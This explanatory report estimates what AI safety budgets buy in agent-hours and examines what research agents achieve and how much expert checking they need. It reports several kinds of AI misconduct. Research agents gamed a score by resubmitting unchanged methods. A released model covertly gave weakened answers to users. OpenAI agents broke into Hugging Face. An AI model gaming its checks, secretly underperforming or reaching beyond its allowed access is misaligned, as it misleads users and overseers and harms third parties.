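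Coefficient's main donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, moved their own Anthropic stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally, according to KSL. That removes a personal financial motive, but the value of the nonprofit's assets still depends on Anthropic's share price until it sells the stake. The Astralis Foundation avoids this problem by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees, but this also excludes it from most of the new wealth.

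Selling is harder for the largest holders, at least for now. Lock-ups prevent most of Anthropic's insiders from diversifying before spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. The OpenAI Foundation's shares have no public market.

Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation could both sell ordinary shares without losing control of the companies. The founders hold 50.1% of Anthropic's votes through a special share with no economic value, and the Foundation appoints OpenAI's board through a separate right. A donor who sells gradually after a lock-up still depends on the share price until the sales are complete, but once the money is in a broad mix of investments, a fall in AI shares would reduce the safety budget much less.

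## Converting a budget into agent-hours

A tenth of the $1.85 billion that philanthropists expect to commit in 2026 would buy about 18.5 million agent-hours at $10 each, enough to run roughly 2,100 AI agents continuously for a year. Most of the uncertainty comes from the hourly price, which could plausibly range from under $1 for a small open-weight model (one that anyone may download and run) to more than $40 for an agent that trains large models as part of its research.

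### The formula

- agent-hours = budget × share spent on agents ÷ cost per agent-hour
- cost per agent-hour = fresh input × its price + cached input × its price + output × its price + machines

Token quantities are in millions per hour, to match the prices. The share of the budget spent on agents is always below 100%, because a research group also pays for salaries, rent and people to check the agents' work.

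Fresh input is text the model reads for the first time, such as the instructions, a newly opened file or the result of a command. Cached input is text that the provider processed at an earlier step and kept for reuse, and it costs much less. Output is everything the model writes, including its reasoning before it acts. Usage records already include reasoning in the output total, so a separate line for it would count it twice, as *WorkFactory* (2026), a paper on training agents for professional work, notes in its cost method. The machines are the computers on which the agent runs its experiments, mainly GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models.

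### Why long tasks reread so much

A language model keeps no memory of a task between one step and the next. To continue, the agent's software has to send it the whole record so far: the instructions, the files, every command and every result. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to that record. The model reads 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 100,000 at the hundredth. Over 100 steps it reads:

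1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5.05 million tokens

A task of 100 steps would involve reading about 5 million tokens, of which only 100,000, or 2%, are new. Doubling the task to 200 steps would quadruple the reading to about 20 million tokens.

Real agents show the same pattern. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran Kimi K3, an open-weight model, 2,700 times on five programming tasks, and 96.3% of the input came from the cache. The table combines that rate with his other figures.

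| Kind of token | Share of tokens | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 3.6% | 13.4% |
| Cached input | 93.7% | 35.5% |
| Output | 2.7% | 51.1% |

Output makes up a tiny share of an agent's tokens but half of the cost. Multiplying the agent's total tokens by the price of fresh input or output therefore greatly overestimates the cost.

Anthropic charges 1.25 times the price of uncached input to cache text for five minutes, and twice the uncached price to cache it for an hour. An agent that waits half an hour for a training run must either pay for the hour of storage or pay for its whole record again afterwards.

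Developers can also keep the record short. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built agents that try to train faults such as deception out of small models. Each agent starts every attempt in a fresh session and relies on a file of notes about earlier attempts. Developers can instead summarise the record partway through a task, but this may not save money. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of agents that work with data, summarising raised the cost per task by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8, depending on the group of models.

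### What real runs have cost

Published costs for research agents range from about $4 to $22 an hour, partly because some include machines and others cover only tokens.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested AI agents on 68 unsolved mathematical conjectures. Each attempt was limited to $300 or 72 hours. Dividing $300 by 72 hours gives $4.17 an hour, but an agent would cost that much only if it reached both limits at the same time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the only model to solve any of the problems, reached the $300 limit long before the 72-hour limit, so it cost more than $4.17 an hour.

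The successful attempts are a better guide. There were 14, including extra attempts with larger budgets, and each lasted 5 to 84 hours and cost $47 to $1,384. The hourly cost ranged from $9 to $22. Together they took 287 hours and cost $4,566, or about $16 an hour. At that rate, $300 lasts 19 hours. The agents could delegate work to subagents, so some of these hours may include several agents working at once.

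The same project shows how easily a wrong price can distort a budget. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software calculated spending using an older model's prices. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 cost $545–572, and Adamczewski and Bloom had to correct for this afterwards.

Two projects on automated alignment research at Anthropic also published hourly costs. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran nine agents for a total of 800 hours on training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, which Anthropic says covers both tokens and model training. Chen and colleagues put the cost of their agents at roughly $4 an hour for tokens alone, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. The two projects used different models and software, so the $18 difference is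 only a rough estimate of what the training compute cost.

### Costs at current prices

Costs in dollars go out of date with every price change, so it helps to convert them into tokens. None of these projects reports tokens per hour, but a price list and Smékal's token shares are enough for an estimate.

**Agents that wait for experiments.** Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8, which probably had the same prices as the later Opus 5: $5 per million tokens of fresh input, $0.50 for cached input and $25 for output. Fresh input made up 3.6% of the tokens, cached input 93.7% and output 2.7%. At those prices, the average is $1.32 per million tokens, so $4 buys about 3 million tokens.

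**Agents that work without pause.** The highest list prices in *Same Context, Different Agents* in early October were $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. If Astra charged those prices, and cached input cost a tenth as much as fresh input, the average price would be $2.65 per million tokens. The mathematics project's $16 an hour would then correspond to about 6 million tokens an hour.

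The difference makes sense because the mathematics agents had no training runs to wait for. Both estimates use token shares from a different model doing different work, so they could easily be wrong by half.

The next table applies both rates to list prices from autumn 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 has cost $8 and $40 since 9 November, down from $10 and $50 for its predecessor (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). The Opus price comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%* (2026), and the cached prices come from Anthropic's price list. The last row uses the lowest prices in *Same Context, Different Agents*, with no discount for cached input. These prices probably belong to GLM, an open-weight model that had the cheapest runs in the study.

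| Model | Fresh input | Cached input | Output | Cost per hour, 3 million tokens | Cost per hour, 6 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (top model) | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | $4.67 | $9.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | $2.61 | $5.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (mid-priced) | $2 | $0.10 | $10 | $1.31 | $2.61 |
| GLM (open-weight) | $0.06 | $0.06 | $0.40 | $0.21 | $0.42 |

An hour of Fable 5.2 at the higher rate costs 0.216 × $8 + 5.62 × $0.20 + 0.162 × $40 = $9.33. Storing the fresh input in the cache for an hour would add $1.73, so $10 an hour is a fair round figure for a top model working without pause. Without caching, the same hour would cost about $53.

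OpenAI's prices are similar. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 and $40, the same as Fable 5.2, and GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 and $10, the same as Sonnet 5.5.

These are averages, and the cost of a particular task can be far from them. When Smékal cut a detailed task description down to a short statement of what the user wanted, costs rose by about 30%. Raising the model's thinking effort from low to maximum increased the average cost of a run from $0.12 to $0.56. In his tests, a single trial run costing 11 cents reduced the typical error in predicting a new task's cost from 161% to 36%. A research group could do a trial run before it asks a funder for a token budget. It should also allow for the cost of runs that crash, which *WorkFactory* leaves out of its cost per task.

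### What a tenth of the money buys

In the main example, 10% of the $1.85 billion, or $185 million, goes to agents. The 10% is only an illustration, because outside groups do not publish their token spending. A year has 8,760 hours, and a person works about 2,000 of them.

| Cost per agent-hour | Agent-hours | Agents running all year | Equivalent in human working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 37.0 million | 4,224 | 18,500 |
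| $10 | 18.5 million | 2,112 | 9,250 |
| $25 | 7.4 million | 845 | 3,700 |

At current prices, $5 an hour pays for Opus 5.5 working without pause, or for Fable 5.2 with long waits between steps. The $10 row covers Fable 5.2 working without pause, and the $25 row leaves money for GPUs. The last column compares only lengths of time.

The $1.85 billion is total commitments. Funders will probably pay out $1–1.4 billion in 2026, and a tenth of that would buy 10–14 million agent-hours at $10 each.

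Anthropic has reported that roughly 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms in 2026, about 14 times the 2,112 in the example. However, the 2,112 is an average over every hour of a year, while the 30,000 is a count at one time, and Anthropic may run far fewer at night or at weekends. Some of the 30,000 may have been waiting for a person or a program and using hardly any tokens. Some may also have been writing product code or doing office work, while the example assumes that every agent works on safety. But the 30,000 covers only one platform, so the company's total could be higher.

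Keeping 30,000 agents running all year would take 263 million agent-hours. At $10 per agent-hour, that is $2.6 billion, more than all outside funders together are committing to AI safety in 2026. If the agents were active only a quarter of the time, the cost would be about $660 million.

### Adding the cost of experiments

Much safety research involves training or running other models, which requires GPUs. Chen and colleagues describe a realistic example in detail. Five agents work in parallel for up to 48 hours on one fault, such as deception. Each proposes a training method, applies it to a small model for about 30 minutes on one H200 (a powerful Nvidia GPU), and receives a score from a separate program. The agents try roughly 150 methods and share their results as they go.

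H200 rental prices vary by supplier and contract length, so this example assumes $4 an hour. It also assumes that the scoring program needs one GPU throughout. The agents use 5 × 48 = 240 agent-hours.

| Item | GPUs rented only for training | One GPU per agent throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, 240 agent-hours at $4 | $960 | $960 |
| GPUs for training, 75 or 240 hours at $4 | $300 | $960 |
| GPU for scoring, 48 hours at $4 | $192 | $192 |
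| **Total** | **$1,452** | **$2,112** |
| **Cost per agent-hour** | **$6.05** | **$8.80** |

Renting GPUs only when an agent needs one is cheaper, but the agent sits idle if none is available. The right-hand column would come to $6.40 per agent-hour at a rental price of $2, and $13.60 at $8.

Larger models change the balance between tokens and machines. In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues had 12 agents work for a week on a model with 72 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts during training), compared with 2–7 billion in the main experiments. That makes 2,016 agent-hours. Suppose each agent had a server with eight H200s:

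- tokens: 2,016 × $4 = $8,064
- GPUs: 2,016 × 8 × $4 = $64,512
- together: $72,576, or $36 per agent-hour

Tokens would then account for 11% of the cost. The eight GPUs are an assumption, but any experiment on models of this size needs several.

The same step applied to the $185 million, with tokens at $10 an hour and each GPU at $4, gives the following.

| GPUs per agent | Cost per agent-hour | Agent-hours | Agents running all year |
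|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 | 18.5 million | 2,112 |
| One shared by two agents | $12 | 15.4 million | 1,760 |
| One | $14 | 13.2 million | 1,508 |
| Eight | $42 | 4.4 million | 503 |

With eight GPUs per agent, $141 million of the $185 million goes to GPUs, and the number of agents falls by three-quarters, to 503. They would use about 4,000 H200s, which have roughly the same processing power as H100s but more memory. Anthropic was using the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025. For research that depends heavily on training, outside groups would have about 0.3% as many chips as one frontier lab, although the lab also needs its chips to serve customers.

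Some safety work needs no GPUs. An agent can review code, write test questions or check a proof on an ordinary computer. Testing a commercial model through its provider's interface doesn't require GPUs either, but researchers pay for the tested model's tokens as well as the agent's. The hardest experiments may cost far more. Chen and colleagues expect some faults to appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, so observing them reliably could take many long runs.

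### Why a lab's dollar may go further

An outside group buys tokens at the list price, while a frontier lab pays only what it costs to produce them. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 6.8 times its cost of serving paying customers. If that ratio applied to research agents, an agent-hour with a list price of $10 would cost Anthropic $1.46. With $185 million, Anthropic could run agents for 127 million hours, which is about 14,400 agents running continuously for a year. An outside group could run 2,112 with the same budget.

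The ratio is an average over everything Anthropic sells, including monthly subscriptions that some people hardly use. Long agent tasks with a lot of cached input may have a higher or lower margin. The ratio also changes fast. Tom's Hardware reports that in the first half of 2025, revenue was $1.16 billion and serving costs were $1.02 billion, a ratio of 1.1. At that ratio, a dollar bought an outsider almost as many tokens as it bought Anthropic. Anthropic has warned that its margins may shrink again as new hardware arrives before the revenue it will support.

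A strong argument against using the production cost is that the lab's own agents may displace paying customers. Anthropic says that demand for Claude exceeds its available computing, so when its agents use a chip, it may have to turn away a customer who would have paid for that capacity. The real cost of the agent-hour therefore includes the lost sale, minus the partner fees and marketing the company avoids, which take about 19% of revenue. An agent-hour with a list price of $10 then costs the lab about $8.10, and its advantage over the outsider nearly disappears.

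The full $8.10 is probably too high, however. The lab can rent more computing at short notice, as Anthropic did on a large scale in the third quarter, and so serve the customer and still run the research. If the extra computing cost twice the usual rate (an invented figure), the agent-hour would cost $2.92. Demand also varies during the day, and research that runs when customers are asleep displaces few sales.

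The production cost is useful for estimating how much research a lab can do with the computing it has already paid for. The forgone sale is more useful for predicting whether a company will choose to do safety research, because managers have to weigh that research against the customers the same chips could serve.

Outside groups can avoid most of the markup by using open-weight models. Any company with suitable chips may sell access to such a model. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) expect this competition to keep prices close to the cost of computing. The saving only helps if the model is good enough for the research.

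### Discounts and research credits

Many users pay less than the prices in the table. Anthropic halves input and output prices for batch jobs, which customers submit in bulk, collecting the results later. Fable 5.2 batch prices are $4 for input and $20 for output. The batch discount applies on top of the discount for cached input.

Batch processing suits work that divides into many independent pieces, such as grading 50,000 answers or writing test questions. It works poorly for an agent that must see the result of one step before taking the next. A project that can move 40% of its token costs into batches cuts its token bill by 20%.

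Customers can also pay more for speed. Fable 5.2 has a fast mode that writes up to 2.5 times as fast at double the token price. An agent that spends nearly all its time writing could use up to 2.5 times as many tokens in an hour, making each agent-hour up to five times as expensive. The same task would cost only twice as much, because the agent would finish it sooner.

Large customers often negotiate lower prices, but the terms are mostly confidential. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which tracked thousands of list prices, points out that if these discounts grew over time, real prices fell faster than published ones. A group spending $100,000 a year has much less bargaining power than a bank spending $50 million, so safety nonprofits probably pay close to list price unless a lab gives them special terms.

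AI companies also give some researchers credits, which pay for the use of their models. At $10 per agent-hour, $1 million in credits buys 100,000 agent-hours. If the average ratio holds, providing those hours costs the company about $146,000. At the same ratio, the British biosecurity lab's credits, worth up to £200 million, might cost OpenAI and Anthropic up to about £29 million, if OpenAI's costs are similar to Anthropic's.

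Like donated chip time, credits are worth less to a research group than the same amount in cash. They also tie the group to one company's models, and a group that publishes criticism of a lab may worry that the lab will not renew them.

### How quickly the answer ages

Any figure for agent-hours needs a date, because the price of reaching a fixed level of ability is falling fast, while running the best available model on hard tasks has become more expensive.

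Gundlach and colleagues measured both trends with data from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used on science, mathematics and programming tests by the price of those tokens at the time. For the most cost-effective models, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They attribute about a threefold yearly improvement to better algorithms, and most of the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. But the cost of running frontier models on the tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and wrote much more reasoning before answering.

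Zhu found that the price per token at constant quality fell more slowly, by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with an uncertainty range of 10% to 59%. He compared 21,024 list prices with a measure of each model's ability. His estimate is lower partly because his index covers the whole market, whereas Gundlach and colleagues focused on the models with the best performance for their price.

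Nearly all of the decline in Zhu's index came from new, better models entering at similar prices. The price of any one model fell by only about 7% a year, so a research group that keeps using the same model hardly benefits. The index also stopped falling in the first seven months of 2026.

Zhu could not establish that the cost per completed task fell. This is weak evidence that it stayed flat, because he had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses and had to apply it to all earlier months. He cites Emberson and Roodman's estimate that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, but says he cannot test it with his own data.

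The table applies these rates to a research task that costs $1,000 today.

| Choice of model | Yearly change | Cost after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Same model as today | Price per token falls 7% | $930 |
| Typical model of the same ability | Price per token falls 40% | $600 |
| Most cost-effective model of the same ability | Cost falls 5–10 times | $100–200 |
| Best model available next year | Cost rises 3–18 times | $3,000–18,000 |

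The first two rows assume that the number of tokens stays the same. The last row reflects a period in which models began to reason at length, and such a steep rise may not continue.

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* draws on a chart by METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete. Ord divided the cost of each task by the time a human expert would need for it. At their most economical, the models cost between $0.40 and $40 per hour of human work. The cost rose steeply near the limit of what a model could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, as much as a human software engineer. OpenAI's o3 reached $350 an hour.

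Ord warns against relying too much on these numbers. The chart covers few models, and METR's prices for the OpenAI models were estimates that may have been several times too high. The models also all date from 2025 or earlier, so the pattern is more useful than the prices.

Hours of human work can't go into the agent-hour formula, which uses the agent's running time. If an agent takes one hour and $20 to do a task that would take a person ten hours, it costs $20 per agent-hour but $2 per hour of human work.

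Cheaper tokens do not always make agent-hours cheaper. Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per token than Fable 5.1 but writes up to 30% faster. At the full 30% speedup, an agent that writes continuously would cost 4% more per hour (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04), though it would also produce 30% more text.

Prices can also go up. According to TecAdmin, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had an introductory price of $2 and $10 that was due to rise to $4 and $20 at the end of November 2026. A nonprofit that planned its 2027 budget at the introductory price would use up its token budget halfway through the year.

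Repeating a known test on each new model needs only a fixed level of ability, so a funder planning a three-year grant can assume that this work will get cheaper, provided the researchers are free to switch models. Work that always needs the best model, such as looking for flaws that weaker models miss, may need a larger token budget every year.

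## What agent-hours yield in safety research, and what limits them

AI agents already do useful safety research when a program can score their results, but they have done badly when only an expert could judge the work. The 18.5 million agent-hours in the earlier example could therefore accomplish a lot on measurable problems. On other work, outside groups would probably run out of people to check the results before they ran out of money.

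### Training out known faults

The agents that Chen and colleagues built reduced all ten faults they worked on. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). The agents could try almost any training method on the small target models, but could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or use the test questions. A separate monitor, also running on Claude, read every method's code before it ran.

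Each fault had three to five public benchmarks, and the score for each benchmark was the share of the safety gap that a method closed:

- share closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model that improved from 40% to 70% would have closed half of its gap (30 of 60 percentage points). The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero. The scoring program also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

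Anthropic reports that the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years of experience submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it.

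On deception, Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal at 20%. The most striking published figures, also for deception, show agents closing 85% of the gap and humans 20%, but they compare the best method in each agent run with the average human proposal.

Anthropic does not treat any of this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test an idea and improve it. The agents had about 150 attempts, and the best of 150 noisy scores is partly luck. If every method truly closed 50% of the gap and the scores had a typical random error of five points, the best of 150 attempts would still score about 63%. Researchers at frontier labs, with more time and resources, might also have produced stronger ideas.

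The agents' main advantage was that they could try many ideas cheaply. At $150 an hour, one human idea cost up to $1,200, so 150 ideas would cost up to $180,000. A full agent run costs roughly $2,000 with rented GPUs.

Most of the agents' ideas were not new. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one published technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, had already used an agent to reduce sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 runs without one.

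Chen and colleagues found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In two-thirds of those cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance. The researchers did not test whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks, which a commercial model would normally go through.

### Research without an automatic score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two not-yet-published papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives inputs unlike its training data. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not look up the answers. Researchers who had written the original papers graded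 the results.

For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for tokens and a separate allowance for GPUs. The agents did the engineering themselves, repairing crashed GPU servers and running hundreds of experiments, and produced complete papers. People had to fix one bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The graders still rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale.

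The agents mainly lacked judgement. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other gave up its ideas after small tests and then argued that no such detector could exist, which its grader called "a huge leap". AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems the human graders later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Both agents finished with more than half of their token budget unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have helped.

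Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew an AI had done the work, and some of the team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in similar ways, which makes a fault in the original software a less likely explanation. Labs have since released stronger models, so the result describes agents as of mid-2026.

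Agents also need help with shorter tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the company's own researchers, who mostly do general AI research. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

### Which safety tasks suit agents

The table sorts some common safety tasks by how easily someone can tell whether the work succeeded. The last column is a judgement based on these experiments.

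| Task | How to tell whether it worked | Suited to agents now? |
|---|---|---|
| Running a known test on a new model | The test's own scoring program | Yes |
| Reducing a fault that has several good benchmarks | Automatic scores and a hidden benchmark | Yes |
| Repeating a published experiment | Comparison with the published result | Mostly |
| Designing a new benchmark | An expert decides whether it measures the right thing | With close supervision |
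| Choosing a question, or dropping a failing approach | Expert judgement, sometimes months later | No |
| Showing that a model has no hidden aims | No agreed test | No |

A task can move up the table if someone builds more than one good benchmark for it. Chen and colleagues found that methods trained against a single benchmark did not work well elsewhere. Agents have nothing to improve against when a danger is so new or rare that nobody has a test for it.

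Using agents for the tasks at the bottom of the table could do harm. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that even honest agents could produce convincing research with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers might then believe that they had made a model safe when they had not, whereas after a failed experiment they would at least know that the problem remains.

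### How many experts the checking needs

The number of experts depends on how long they spend checking every 100 agent-hours. If each expert works 2,000 hours a year and does nothing else:

- experts needed = agent-hours ÷ 100 × checking hours per 100 agent-hours ÷ 2,000

For 18.5 million agent-hours, every hour of checking per 100 agent-hours requires 92.5 experts.

By one count, organisations working on technical AI safety had about 620 full-time staff in September 2025, and policy and other non-technical groups had about 490. Roughly 90 of the 620 worked at frontier labs, leaving about 530 outside. If that number grew at 21% a year, the average rate in the count, it reached about 640 by September 2026. The true figure is probably higher, because although the count lists one organisation twice, it misses many academics who study safety without working for a safety organisation.

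Nobody has published a standard rate for checking, but the experiments suggest some plausible ones:

- **Scored work:** One run of Chen and colleagues' agents takes up to 240 agent-hours. If an expert spends one eight-hour day on the winning method, that is 3.3 hours per 100.
- **Open-ended work:** Kirgis and colleagues say that proper grading takes experts days. Two eight-hour days for an agent that ran for 144 hours come to 11 hours per 100, or less if its helper agents count separately.
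- **All human work:** OpenAI's research organisation uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, which is 32 human hours per 100 agent-hours. This includes everything its researchers do, so it is far above the time they spend checking.

The table applies these rates, and a very low one, to the 18.5 million agent-hours. It uses the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid.

| Human hours per 100 agent-hours | Experts needed | Share of the 640 | Cost of their time |
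|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93 | 14% | $28 million |
| 3.3 | 308 | 48% | $93 million |
| 11 | 1,028 | 161% | $308 million |
| 32 | 2,984 | 466% | $895 million |

If every 100 agent-hours needed about seven hours of checking, or roughly four minutes per agent-hour, all 640 people would be busy full time. Checking starts to cost more than the agents at almost the same point, because 6.7 hours of an expert's time costs $1,000, the same as 100 agent-hours at $10 each.

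If the $185 million had to cover expert checking as well as agent time, it would buy much less agent time. With 11 hours of checking per 100 agent-hours, each 100 agent-hours would cost about $2,670 in total. The budget would then cover 6.9 million agent-hours, and checking them would take about 385 experts, still 60% of the estimated workforce.

AI safety research fellowships will produce an estimated 2,000–2,500 graduates in 2026, more people than the whole field employed in 2025. These graduates could rerun code and look for ordinary mistakes, but many may lack the experience to notice when a well-run experiment answers the wrong question.

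AI reviewers could take over some of the checking. Claude monitors read every attempt in Chen and colleagues' study, which no human team could have done for the same price. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, but both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether it would have accepted a good one.

### Access to models and chips

Some of the most relevant experiments require models that only a lab has. Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. An outside group could not have run this experiment because it had no access to the early version.

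Researchers outside the labs can do such work on open-weight models, whose internal workings they can inspect and change. The main experiments used only open-weight models, and Anthropic has published the software. But a method that works on a small open model may not work on a frontier model, and an outside group usually needs help from the lab that built it to find out.

Companies also restrict what customers may do with released models. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about frontier AI development without telling the user, according to Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had disclosed the practice in a 319-page safety document. The limits covered areas such as large-scale training systems and chip design, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle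 East's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Restrictions After Research Community's Pushback*.

Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers protested, it apologised and promised to make the limits visible, though not to remove them. Most research on small models probably falls outside the restricted areas, but hidden limits are a serious problem for anyone measuring what a model can do, because testers who receive weakened answers will underestimate the model. Kirgis and colleagues did not run their research test on Fable 5 because of these limits.

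Research on biological risks faces a separate restriction. Anthropic routed Fable 5 requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the less capable Opus 5, and planned to give approved biologists fuller access later. The US government also ordered restrictions on Fable 5 within days of its release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. A research group that depends on one model can lose access mid-project.

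GPU supply matters most for long experiments. If each of Chen and colleagues' 150 methods had needed a three-day run on eight GPUs, testing them all would have taken 86,400 GPU-hours and cost about $346,000 at $4 per GPU-hour. With five eight-GPU servers, the tests would have taken 90 days, however fast the agents came up with ideas.

Outside groups compete with the labs for these chips, and the labs rarely leave theirs idle. In August, OpenAI's new security rules cut the computing for one class of models by 59% in a week, and its researchers moved about 85% of the freed capacity to other models.

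### The shortage of grantmakers

Agent-hours and experts both need funding, and the staff shortage that Coefficient Giving reports slows its grantmaking. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of its AI teams, argues that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unused for another year. He expects a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. At those rates, moving another $1 billion a year would take 10 to 33 new grantmakers.

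The writer Scott Alexander found this hard to believe. He named five organisations that he thought could each put another $10 million to good use: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. He also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires people, sometimes including him, for a month or two to distribute millions of dollars. He argued that if this works, Coefficient should be able to do the same, and that if good grantmaking is too hard for temporary staff, the fund may be doing harm and should stop.

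Muehlhauser replied that an organisation Coefficient likes can still have a funding gap for several reasons:

- it wants money from other funders, so that it depends less on Coefficient;
- the extra spending would do some good, but less than Coefficient's other options;
- its needs grew soon after its last grant, and Coefficient cannot reassess every grantee every few months;
- it is waiting for a review that nobody has had time to do.

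He added that the new staff would spend much of their time starting new projects, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly chooses among applications.

The last two reasons partly support Alexander, because they concern groups that Coefficient already knows and could fund quickly with less checking. But his five examples total $50 million, or 5% of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026, so faster decisions about familiar groups would not be enough to spend another $1 billion.

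Coefficient approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute 12 days after the first conversation, and it launched Project Tailwind to find and fund people who want to start ambitious safety organisations. It also encourages grantees to ask for more computing and higher salaries, which lets each grantmaker give out more money. Coefficient considers money more valuable now than in two years because organisations need time to hire and plan.

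### Proposals for spending billions

Some proposals avoid the shortage of researchers by spending the money on other things. One from 2026 would put billions into films, advertising, lobbying and election campaigns, industries that can already use such sums. It contrasts the $105 million the AI industry spent on federal lobbying in 2025 with the $310,000 spent by one safety group's political arm. American charities cannot legally fund election campaigns, so donors would have to pay for that part through other channels.

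These plans could use a lot of money, but that is a weak argument for them, because an advertising campaign can cost $1 billion and change nothing. The proposal cites a documentary about AI with an Oscar-winning director that sold only about 64,000 cinema tickets.

The same proposal includes hiring senior researchers away from AI companies at $500,000 to $1 million a year each. Hiring a thousand would cost $500 million to $1 billion a year and more than double the estimated outside technical workforce. This would ease the checking problem directly, if that many were willing to move.

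The safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman thinks AI labour is one of the few things donors might be able to spend almost unlimited money on, in a period when AI systems rapidly improve their successors and agents can do much of the safety work. He estimates that donors may have almost $100 billion for AI safety, while safety nonprofits use about $1 billion a year and the remaining opportunities are already several times worse than the average grant. But he doubts that donors could effectively spend $10 billion or more on AI labour, and he recommends giving more now.

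The time needed to check agents' work supports his doubt, at least for today's agents. At $10 an hour, $10 billion buys a billion agent-hours. Even one hour of expert checking per 100 agent-hours would occupy 5,000 experts for a year.

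## Whether the gap makes outside funding marginal

Outside funding adds little when it pays for work that AI companies would soon do themselves. It can add much more when it pays for independent evidence or political pressure, which companies have little reason to supply. For other work, how much company spending reduces the effect of outside funding depends on whether safety work has to keep pace with capability research, which nobody has measured.

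### The case for calling it marginal

Frontier labs spend roughly 20 to 50 times as much on research as outside funders commit to safety. They can study their newest models before anyone else, they get tokens at production cost, and they pay salaries that nonprofits cannot match. If a safety problem can be solved with labour and compute, a lab can usually apply more of both.

Labs also have commercial reasons to spend on safety. Business customers don't want an agent that attacks another company, and a serious accident brings lawsuits and regulators. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models and moved staff to security and safety. It also began to require monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. These measures didn't need donor money, though OpenAI's *The Hugging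 Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they brought "significant cost and delays to frontier research".

One effective altruist argued after the break-in that donors should judge safety work by its effect after everyone else has reacted to it. Two reactions matter most:

- **Companies:** A company does safety work until the commercial benefit no longer covers the cost. If a nonprofit publishes a method that the company would have developed a few months later, the company saves the money and total safety hardly changes.
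- **Governments:** Visible accidents make voters and officials more willing to regulate. Work that prevents small, visible accidents therefore also removes some of the pressure for rules.

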